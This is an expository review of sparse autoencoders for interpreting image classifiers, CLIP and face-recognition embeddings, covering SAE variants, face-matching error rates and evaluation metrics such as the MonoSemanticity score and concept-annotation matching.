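# Sparse autoencoders in vision and face-recognition models: what has been shown and what remains unverified

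## Sparse autoencoders, image networks and face templates

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network used to interpret the internal activity of a larger one. At each layer, the larger network represents its input as a list of numbers called an activation vector, and people can rarely tell what any single number stands for. The SAE reconstructs this vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction tracks one property with an everyday name, such as stripes, a beak or eyeglasses. They have applied SAEs to language models, image classifiers, models that link images with text, and the networks that face-recognition systems use to compare people.

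Early SAEs worked directly on the pixels of small images and learned features such as edges, according to *Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026), a defence of the method. The current wave began with text. In autumn 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) described SAEs trained on the activations of small language models. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) extended this to Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. A month later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reported an SAE with 16 million units for OpenAI's GPT-4. SAE research moved to images and faces the same year, when researchers searched for curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1 and published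 a first study of a face-recognition model.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

One way to look for meaning in an activation vector is to examine its individual coordinates, called neurons. Sometimes a neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single concept. Often it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to more than one. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars.

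The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore give each of many features its own direction, although an active feature would make features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. This interference is a small problem if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

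In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that this can happen. They trained tiny networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spread like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so a feature at full strength adds nearly a third of its value to the reading for each neighbour, and a nonlinear step has to filter that out. How much width a layer needs in general is still an open question. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map can read back every combination of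 nonzero features only if the layer's width is nearly quadratic in the number of nonzero features.

Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. There are two further reasons for caution. First, polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different prediction. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Their argument concerns cross-entropy loss, the usual objective for language models, image classifiers and most face-recognition networks. Second, an SAE is built out of single lines, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features with a clear meaning have a more complicated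 shape.

This leaves open whether an SAE is worth training. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be a good basis for study even if the hypothesis that inspired it turned out to be partly false.

### Encoder, code and decoder

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x, with d numbers, into a longer vector z with m numbers, most of them zero. The decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

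z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Dz = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry zᵢ is called a latent, or in many papers a "feature" and in some a "sparse neuron". Column dᵢ of D is its dictionary vector, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The equations don't guarantee that a latent matches a concept, meaning a property that people can name, so this has to be tested empirically.

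Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small over a large collection of activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the code, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Without an extra constraint, training could lower the penalty without changing x̂ by halving every latent and doubling every dictionary vector. Most designs therefore fix the dictionary vectors at length 1, while Templeton and colleagues multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its dictionary vector.

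The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer it describes. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Recovering a long vector from a short one is generally impossible, and it is possible here only because very few entries of the long vector are nonzero. Stronger algorithms for this problem exist, but Bricken and colleagues did not use them, partly because they might recover features that the network itself cannot read, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers.

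A few measures recur in almost every paper. L0 is the number of latents active for an input, usually given as an average; lower is sparser. Reconstruction error is the distance between x and x̂. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always guessing the average activation, so 1 means no better than that guess and 0 means perfect reconstruction. A dead latent never activates on the data. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the latents were dead in their SAE with one million latents, and about 65% were dead in the one with 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to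 reconstruct the remaining error.

### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose an activation vector is x = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and the dictionary has four vectors: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). In this example, the autoencoder has no offsets and keeps only the largest latent (k = 1). Its encoder is the transpose of its decoder, as in the work of Cunningham and colleagues.

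The encoder takes the dot product of x with each dictionary vector and gets 0.8, 0.6, 0.96 and −0.8. The third latent therefore fires at 0.96, and the others are set to zero. The decoder returns 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.576, 0.768). Subtracting this from x leaves (0.224, −0.168), so the squared error is 0.0502 + 0.0282 = 0.0784.

The value 0.96 is also the cosine of the angle between x and its reconstruction, because x and the third dictionary vector both have length 1. For a unit vector, the squared error equals one minus the squared cosine whenever the reconstruction has the length that minimizes the error for its direction. This is always true for this encoder with one active latent, so the squared error here is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784.

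With two it may not. Set k = 2, and the first latent, at 0.8, joins the third. The reconstruction becomes (1.376, 0.768) and the squared error jumps to 0.36, because the two dictionary vectors overlap and the shared part counts twice. Yet the *direction* has improved, with the cosine up from 0.96 to 0.991. For a system that compares only directions, as face recognition does, the reconstruction with the larger error is the better of the two. (A trained encoder can learn to correct for the overlap: weights of 0.35 and 0.75 on the same two dictionary vectors give x exactly.)

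The same example shows that a low error does not rule out an SAE having merged two properties into one latent. The vector x is also exactly 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1). Suppose the network had stored "beard" on the first axis and "eyeglasses" on the second. With k = 1, the SAE would blend them into one latent, and its error would still be below 8%.

### The variants and the faults they address

Later designs keep the decoder but change how latents become active. In the table, a is the encoder's raw output, E(x − b) + c.

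| Variant | Which latents are active, and how strongly | What makes the code sparse |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | every latent with aᵢ > 0, at strength aᵢ | penalty on the sum of the latents |
| Gated | every latent with aᵢ > 0, at a strength computed from a rescaled and shifted copy of aᵢ | penalty on the positive part of a only |
| JumpReLU | every latent with aᵢ above its own learned threshold θᵢ, at strength aᵢ | penalty on the number of active latents |
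| TopK | the k largest aᵢ for each input | the choice of k |
| BatchTopK | the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs | the choice of k, as an average |
| Matryoshka | any of the rules above | the rule chosen, plus separate reconstructions from the first m₁, m₂, … latents |

The L1 penalty reduces the size of active latents as well as their number. Suppose a latent should equal 1. Minimising (1 − z)² + λz gives z = 1 − λ/2, so at λ = 1 the SAE returns half the correct value, even though it could have reconstructed the input perfectly. This bias is called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the Gated SAE to remove it by deciding whether a latent is active separately from estimating its strength, and applying the penalty only to the decision. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for a comparable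 reconstruction. A small double-blind rating exercise was inconclusive about which of the two had more readable latents.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU to address a related fault. The encoder's raw output for a latent is often slightly above zero when the feature is absent, and a ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the offset c removes them but also understates every true detection. JumpReLU instead sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The threshold is hard to train because a tiny change in it usually changes nothing for a given input and so provides no gradient. The paper therefore uses an approximate gradient in a narrow window around the threshold.

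TopK keeps only the k largest values. This removes the L1 penalty and the shrinkage it causes, and lets researchers set L0 directly instead of repeatedly tuning λ, as earlier designs required. Gao and colleagues found that TopK beat the ReLU design at every comparable level of sparsity, and that its advantage grew with the size of the SAE.

One drawback of a fixed k is that it assigns the same number of latents to a blank wall as to a crowded street. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead fixes the total number of active latents across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. In a test on a language model, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold determines which latents are active, so the code for one input no longer depends on the rest of its batch. Compared with JumpReLU on the language model Gemma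 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every setting, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda did not test whether people could read the latents, and assumed they would be about as readable as TopK's because the methods are similar.

Matryoshka SAEs address the sparsity objective itself, which can distort what the latents stand for. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe three distortions:

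- Splitting: a broad latent such as "punctuation mark" disappears, and separate latents for commas, periods and question marks take its place.
- Absorption: a broad latent survives with holes in it. In a small SAE trained on children's stories, one latent fired on female words and names. In a larger SAE its counterpart stopped firing on "Lily", because a latent for that one name had taken the case over.
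- Composition: two independent properties such as "red" and "triangle" merge into a latent for red triangles, as the beard and eyeglasses did above.

All three reduce the number of active latents, and they get worse as dictionaries grow. An SAE of faces could likewise end up with an "eyeglasses" latent that doesn't activate on sunglasses. Changing the activation rule does not help. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives a toy example with twelve perpendicular features in which a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, still shows clear absorption between a parent feature and its child.

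A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs x from the first m₁ latents alone, then from the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary, and is trained on the sum of the errors. Since the early latents must reconstruct x without the later ones, they have to stay general. In a toy model with known features, this design recovered the parent features that a standard SAE had learned with gaps, at a slightly higher reconstruction error. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) observes that nothing in the design guarantees the same latents when training is repeated.

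### Where an SAE attaches in an image network

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one activation vector per token. In an image network, researchers can attach an SAE in at least three places, and the choice affects what a latent can mean.

In a convolutional network, each layer holds a grid of positions with one number per channel at every position. The last stage of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels, so an SAE trained on the channel vector at each position gets 49 training examples from one picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares and keeps a vector, called a patch token, for each square. A 224 × 224 pixel picture cut into 16 × 16 pixel squares gives 196 patch tokens. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses activation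 vectors from an intermediate layer of a vision transformer. An SAE can also use the pooled embedding, the single vector that the network outputs for the whole picture.

Channel vectors and patch tokens each have a location, so researchers can map where in a picture a latent fires. In a transformer, this map can mislead because attention layers copy information between patches, so a token may hold evidence from elsewhere in the picture. A latent on a pooled embedding has no location. Researchers must guess its meaning from the images in the dataset that activate it most strongly, and those images may have a lot in common, which can make it hard to tell which shared feature the latent responds to. The nearest counterpart in text is an SAE trained on embeddings of whole passages, as in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

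The amount of data also differs. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors and found that more data made the latents sharper. A collection of 17 million face photographs, which is large for the field, yields 17 million pooled embeddings, about 470 times fewer.

Whether single coordinates are worth interpreting also depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues say a layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture singles out its coordinates, such as a ReLU applied to each channel of a convolutional network. The scoring of face embeddings does not single out any coordinates. One could apply the same rotation to every stored embedding, changing all 512 numbers in each, and every comparison between two faces would give the same result. So there is little reason to expect any single number in a face embedding to represent something, and more reason to look for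 directions in the embedding space.

### How a face-recognition system reaches a decision

A detector first finds the face in a photograph and a few landmarks on it, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. In a step called alignment, software then shifts, turns and scales the picture until the landmarks sit at standard positions, and crops it, often to 112 × 112 pixels. A convolutional network or vision transformer turns the crop into an embedding, commonly of 512 numbers. The system stores this embedding as the person's template and compares the embeddings of later photographs with it.

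The network learns its embedding by classifying the people in a training set. Its last layer holds one vector per identity, and training pushes each face towards the vector of the right person and away from the others. Plain classification puts little further pressure on the embedding once the right identity scores highest, which leaves different people too close together for comparing strangers later. Margin-based training lowers the right identity's score during training. If θ is the angle between a face's embedding and the vector of its true identity, CosFace (2018) replaces cos θ with cos θ − m, and ArcFace (2019) replaces it with cos(θ + m). For a face 40° from its identity vector, the plain value is 0.77. With the usual margins, 0.35 for CosFace and 0.5 radians for ArcFace, it falls to 0.42 and 0.36, so the network has to pull the face much closer to reach the same loss. AdaFace (2022)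 varies the margin with image quality, which it estimates from the length of the embedding before normalisation, so that blurred and unrecognisable faces do not dominate training. After training, developers discard the identity layer and use the rest of the network on people it has never seen.

To compare two faces the system scales both templates to length 1 and multiplies them number by number. The sum is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for identical directions, near 0 for unrelated ones. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match. Two error rates describe the result:

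- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people whose score reaches the threshold.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person whose score falls short of it.

Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so either figure means little without the other. Operators usually fix the FMR at a small value, such as one in 10,000, and report the resulting FNMR.

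Three datasets recur in this work. Glint360K is a training set of about 17 million photographs of some 360,000 people. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling", which make it convenient for checking whether a latent matches a concept. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is a test set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, taken from news pages on the web. LFW is a weak test of security because its standard protocol has only 3,000 pairs of different people. A single false match gives an FMR of one in 3,000, so the test cannot measure the lower rates at which real systems operate.

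A face-recognition system usually provides only a score to explain its decision. In *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Plesh, Križaj and colleagues write that this leaves practitioners unsure which visual features led to the decision. An SAE trained on face templates might identify those features, but that depends on several claims that papers often fail to distinguish.

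### Four claims to keep apart

The easiest claim to test is that an SAE reconstructs activations well, but the result depends on the measure used. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's own activations with the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the SAE scored 98.2% on a common scale where 0% means replacing the activations with zeros. By their preferred comparison, GPT-4 with the SAE in place performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. They also note that an SAE with unlimited latents and k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a latent to every possible vector, but would explain nothing.

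For face templates, the useful measure of an SAE's reconstruction is how much it changes comparison scores. Suppose the templates of two photographs of one person have a cosine similarity of 0.5 (an angle of 60°), and an SAE rebuilds one of them with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original (an angle of 16°). The new score can lie anywhere from 0.24 to 0.72, depending on the direction of the error. In 512 dimensions, an error in a random direction would barely change the score, but an SAE's errors need not be random, so their effect can be determined only by measuring the false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) on the rebuilt templates.

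*Understandability* is the claim that people can say what a latent responds to. Cunningham and colleagues tested it by having a language model describe each latent from sample texts, then use the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. For the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, the correlations between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. On average, the SAE did better than standard statistical decompositions in the network's early layers, about as well as one of them by layer 4, and hardly better than any of them in the last layer. High scores can also mislead. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "stop" gets a high score because it covers every case where the feature fires, though it also covers many where it doesn't. Describing a face latent as "eyeglasses"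 could fail in the same way if the latent fires only on thick black frames.

A latent has a *causal role* if it affects what the network does, and a latent can be readable without having one. Testing for a causal role requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes the latent, or the input property it seems to track, and measures the effect. The training loss given above depends only on the activations, not on their effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage because those effects remain available as an independent check. Cunningham and colleagues ran such a check on sentences in which a language model must name the right person, and they needed to edit fewer latents than principal components to shift its answer. Image classifiers allow a similar test because they output a probability for each class. A face network outputs only a template, so a latent's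 effect can be seen only in the scores from comparing that template with others.

*Usefulness* means that the SAE does a job better than a simpler tool would. A method can pass the other three tests and fail this one, as SAEs often have in language models. Two large evaluations found that they did worse than simple baselines both at detecting a given concept and at steering a model towards one. Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs do worse at detection because a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activation it came from, so a classifier trained on the activation has at least as much information to use. They argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody had specified in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, similarly distinguishes between recoverability, interpretability and utility in its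 subtitle.

Plesh and colleagues used a simple method, without an SAE, to find a "smile" direction in face templates. Using labelled photographs, they subtracted the average template of neutral faces from the average template of smiling faces. They could add the difference to any template and view the result with a second network that turns templates back into pictures.

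## Human ratings, automatic scores and labelled concepts in image models

Plesh and colleagues could compute a "smile" direction because the smiling faces were already labelled. An SAE produces thousands of unlabelled latents, so researchers usually start with a latent's top-activating images, the dataset images on which it responds most strongly. Some studies only inspect these images, while others use them to score the latent or compare the latents with human labels for the images.

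Researchers had found neurons in InceptionV1 that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, but the series had gaps. In an early vision study, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found latents that filled gaps in the series. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into latents with narrower meanings. Later researchers rarely knew so clearly which features to look for, because few properties of photographs form a series as regular as curve orientation.

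Much of the later work concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a koala" and choosing the closest. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts during Adaptation*, introduced PatchSAE, which uses CLIP's patch tokens to show where in a picture each latent fires. They described latents for shapes, colours and kinds of object. They also found that when CLIP was adapted to a new task by tuning its prompts, concepts already present in the original model explained most of the gain.

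### A score for how alike the images are

Inspecting latents by eye is slow, and a wide SAE has tens of thousands of them. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed an automatic substitute, the MonoSemanticity score (MS). It needs a set of images and a second image encoder, separate from the SAE. Let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity between the second encoder's embeddings of images n and m. Let ãₙ be the latent's activation on image n, rescaled so that its lowest value in the set becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Then

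MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. The score is an average similarity in which a pair counts fully if both images activate the latent at its maximum, and not at all if either leaves it at its minimum. Suppose a latent has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.5 on two koala photographs and 0.2 on a truck. The koalas have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to the truck. The three pairs have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

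(The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That cannot have produced the published values, because a latent that is silent on most images would then score close to zero, and some latents in the paper score 1.00. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), who use the score in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, print the version given here.)

Pach and colleagues mostly used DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without captions or class labels, as the second encoder. They then checked the score against human judgement. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, 71 people compared pairs of image grids for two cents an answer. Each grid held the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit, either a raw CLIP neuron or a latent from an SAE for CLIP or for SigLIP, a similar model from Google. The question was "Which set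 of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the majority answer counted.

The majority chose the unit with the higher score in 79% of cases, averaged over score gaps from 0 to 0.9. For gaps below 0.1, this fell to 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. For gaps between 0.8 and 0.9, it was 93.5% according to the main text, but all 63 pairs according to the appendix. Score gaps within one SAE are usually small. In one of the better SAEs in the study, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.19, so two random latents will mostly differ by less than 0.3, a range where agreement was between 56% and 71%. The score is therefore better at separating very good latents from very bad ones than at ranking those in the middle.

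### The gain over raw neurons

Pach and colleagues trained their SAEs on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows their results for CLIP's final 768-number embedding, with about 20 latents active per image and DINOv2 as the second encoder.

| Units scored | BatchTopK: mean MS | best MS | variance explained | Matryoshka: mean MS | best MS | variance explained |
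|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 latents | 0.12 | 0.57 | 70.1% | 0.16 | 0.82 | 66.8% |
| 3,072 latents | 0.19 | 0.78 | 77.1% | 0.23 | 0.89 | 74.1% |
| 12,288 latents | 0.16 | 0.85 | 78.6% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 77.6% |
| 49,152 latents | 0.13 | 1.00 | 79.1% | 0.13 | 1.00 | 78.2% |

The 768 raw neurons had a mean of 0.01, and the best of them was also at 0.01. An SAE with no more latents than the embedding has neurons did much better, and about 90% of its latents beat the raw neurons, so the gain does not come only from having more units. The gain is much smaller in the middle of the network, where the latents at layer 11 of CLIP had a mean between 0.03 and 0.06.

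Wider dictionaries tend to have a higher best score and more latents above any given score. But the mean score peaks at around 3,000 to 6,000 latents and then falls, because most of the extra latents in a very wide dictionary score poorly.

Sparsity has a stronger effect. As the number of active latents per image fell from 50 to 20 to 1, the mean score rose from 0.07 to 0.16 to 0.37, while the variance explained fell from 75% to 67% to 31%. SAEs that were more readable by this measure therefore reconstructed CLIP's embeddings less well. The caption for these figures gives a width of 12,288, but the values for 20 active latents match those for the SAE with a width of 768.

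The comparison with raw neurons is less clear than it looks from the scores. In all five layers tested, the raw neurons averaged 0.0135, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. Real neurons should differ more than that. The most likely explanation is the rescaling step. A raw neuron has some positive or negative value on every image, so after rescaling most images fall near the middle of the range and keep a substantial weight. Suppose a neuron reaches 1 on 50 photographs of parrots and stays near 0.5 on 49,950 other pictures. The parrots make up about 1,200 of 1.25 billion pairs, so the score is essentially the average similarity of two random photographs. If every value below the parrots' were set to zero, the score would rise to the similarity of the parrots to one another, even though the top-activating images would be the same.

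Part of the gap between neurons and latents therefore arises because latents are usually zero, whatever they stand for. Thresholding the raw neurons before scoring them would make the comparison fairer. Another reason for caution is that Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that the average MS hardly changed when they replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one.

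The user study does not settle this either. It included raw neurons, but it reports results by score gap, not by whether a grid came from a neuron or a latent.

### Similar pictures are not the same as one concept

Whether images look alike is an imperfect guide to whether they share a single nameable property. A latent for stripes might fire on zebras, shirts and awnings, which share one concept, but an encoder that mainly compares objects would give those images a low similarity. Close-up photographs of koalas share an animal, grey fur and a camera distance, so a high score does not show which of these the latent tracks. The question for the Mechanical Turk workers had the same ambiguity because it asked about similarity and focus together. Their agreement supports MS more as a measure of likeness than of single concepts.

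An additional experiment by Pach and colleagues suggests that the score favours narrow latents. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist pictures of living things, with nested groups of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each latent, they measured how far down the taxonomy its top-activating images still shared a group. The latents in the last group were the most specific on average, and those in the first two groups were among the least specific. The mean MS rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last. A latent for a whole class of animals may be as monosemantic as one for a single family, but its images are more varied, so its score will tend to be lower.

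At the other extreme, a score that rounds to 1.00 requires almost identical images. A latent that fires on only two near-duplicate photographs would get this score. The best latents in the widest SAEs score 1.00, but this is therefore weak evidence that those SAEs contain better concepts.

The scores also depend on the second encoder. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model, raw neurons scored about 0.48 and SAE latents averaged between 0.52 and 0.63. The order was the same and the scores agreed with human ratings about as well, but the gap looked much smaller. A score of 0.5 would be excellent with DINOv2 but ordinary with the CLIP model.

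Jacquier and colleagues compute similarity with the same encoder whose embeddings the SAE decomposes, which introduces a circularity. A latent fires when an embedding points far enough along the latent's encoder direction, so the embeddings of any two images that activate it strongly share a component. If both have a cosine of 0.7 with that direction, the shared component alone adds 0.7² = 0.49 to their similarity, whether or not the direction means anything. The scores can still be used to compare two SAEs trained on the same embeddings, but they are weaker evidence of whether a person would recognise a concept.

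### Matching latents to labelled birds and objects

Klotz and colleagues avoided the second encoder by using images that people had already labelled. One dataset, CUB, has photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill. The other, COCO, has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on pooled embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2.

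The comparison between a latent and an attribute treats the latent as a yes-or-no detector that fires whenever its activation is above zero. The F1 score combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of labelled images on which the latent fires. For example, if 100 images carry the label "striped breast" and a latent fires on 60 images, 50 of them labelled, its precision is 0.83, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 2 × 50 / (60 + 100) = 0.625.

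When an attribute is split across several latents, scoring only one of them can understate how well the SAE captures it. The matching rule therefore builds a small group. It picks the best latent, removes the labelled images on which that latent fires, picks the latent that best covers the remaining labelled images, and repeats. The group counts as active if any member fires. In the example, a second latent that fires on 40 other images, 30 of them labelled, brings the group to 80 correct firings out of 100 and an F1 of 0.8. The search stops when F1 no longer improves or, by default, at three latents. With a limit of 20, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five.

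Larger dictionaries are more likely to produce a match by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Groups of latents did better than single latents throughout. For a Matryoshka SAE on COCO, groups scored 0.34 above the untrained baseline with a dictionary of 256 latents and 0.40 above it with 2,048. Scores were lower on CUB, the bird dataset, which the researchers attribute to COCO having fewer and more distinct categories. On CUB, every type of SAE scored well below a linear classifier trained directly on the embeddings for each attribute, so the embeddings contain information about the attributes that the SAEs do not isolate, at least not in groups of three latents.

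A latent can match a labelled concept well because it responds to something that often appears with that concept. The four top-activating images for one latent matched to COCO's "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. The images look coherent as a set, but the label would still be wrong. In another case, latents matched to "orange upperparts" fired on birds that were orange underneath.

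Klotz and colleagues tested for this by using an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. After checks, the benchmark had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. For each pair, the researchers recorded whether the group of latents matched to the new attribute switched on and whether the group matched to the old one switched off. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) is the average change for added attributes minus the average change for removed ones. It is zero if the edits have no effect on the latents.

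The two measures often diverged. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's bird embeddings, label matching improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then dropped sharply. An SAE can therefore fit the labels better while its latents track the labelled thing less well. On COCO, the correlation between the two scores across SAEs was close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents.

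The edits were imperfect. In a blind recheck, reviewers rejected 10.7% of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed. Groups matched to attributes that the edit should have left unchanged also changed state in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The researchers call this drift low, but 21% seems high for a test of selectivity.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionaries and found the best balance at 16 to 32 active latents, whereas MS keeps rising as the number of active latents falls to one. Their advice on dictionary size may not carry over to datasets larger than CUB, which has fewer than 12,000 photographs. On CUB, the reconstruction error of two SAE types grew with the dictionary, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of overfitting. The method also depends on labels, so even a clear latent cannot match anything if nobody annotated the property it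 represents.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, a broader survey of image encoders, image generators and language models that accept pictures. They found that latents in image encoders carried meaning, reflected the hierarchy of categories in the underlying model, and helped to detect images unlike the training data. Agreement with a hierarchy is a looser requirement than a match to one attribute. A latent that fires on dogs and a few wolves fits a hierarchy of animal categories well but would still lose precision as a detector of dogs.

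### Nested dictionaries and extra penalties

The Matryoshka design is meant to keep broad latents from breaking up. In the table above, it raised the mean MS by 0.03 to 0.04 at every size except the largest, 49,152 latents, where it had no advantage. It also lowered the variance explained by one to three percentage points. On COCO, however, Klotz and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs trained on CLIP responded less well to edited images than the other three types did.

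Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, built a different nested SAE for CLIP. It reconstructs each embedding several times with an increasing number of active latents, whereas the usual Matryoshka design uses an increasing share of the dictionary. Its reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, with about 80% of the latents at zero. About a fifth of the dictionary is therefore active for each image, far more than the 20 latents Pach and colleagues allowed, so the two sets of results reflect different trade-offs between accuracy and sparsity. The researchers could name more than 120 concepts among the SAE's latents.

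Jacquier and colleagues kept the ordinary TopK design and added a penalty during training. A latent can be weakly active on thousands of unrelated images without increasing the usual loss, as long as TopK discards those activations. One penalty pushes these discarded activations towards zero. Another penalises the sum of the activations divided by the square root of their summed squares. This ratio is 1 for one active latent and 2 for four equally active ones, so the penalty favours codes dominated by a few latents. Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects at least once in the current batch, because penalising the rest tends to make them stop activating altogether.

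With k = 32 on ImageNet, the penalty on discarded activations raised the mean MS from 0.498 to 0.526 for CLIP. The increase was larger for a vision transformer trained on class labels, from 0.346 to 0.474, and tiny for SigLIP2, from 0.586 to 0.594. The ratio penalty generally raised MS less. Neither penalty made reconstruction much worse. However, the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by its effect on MS, so some increase was to be expected.

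Class purity, a more independent check, is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to the ImageNet class on which it fires most often. The penalty on discarded activations raised class purity from 22% to 28% for CLIP and from 24% to 38% for the transformer trained on labels. Even with the penalty, most of the images that activated CLIP latents came from outside each latent's main class. Such low purity would be a serious fault in a latent labelled "zebra", but not in a latent for stripes.

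### Latents that depend on the rest of the picture

A label such as "dog" also doesn't show how much of the picture the latent uses. The latent might respond to a patch of fur or to information from the whole animal. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call this the latent's information scope and measure it on patch tokens from CLIP's last layer. They take two overlapping crops of a picture, shifted by one patch, so that most patches appear in both with identical pixels. A latent that responds to local content should fire on the same patches in both crops, while one that depends on wider context may fire on different patches.

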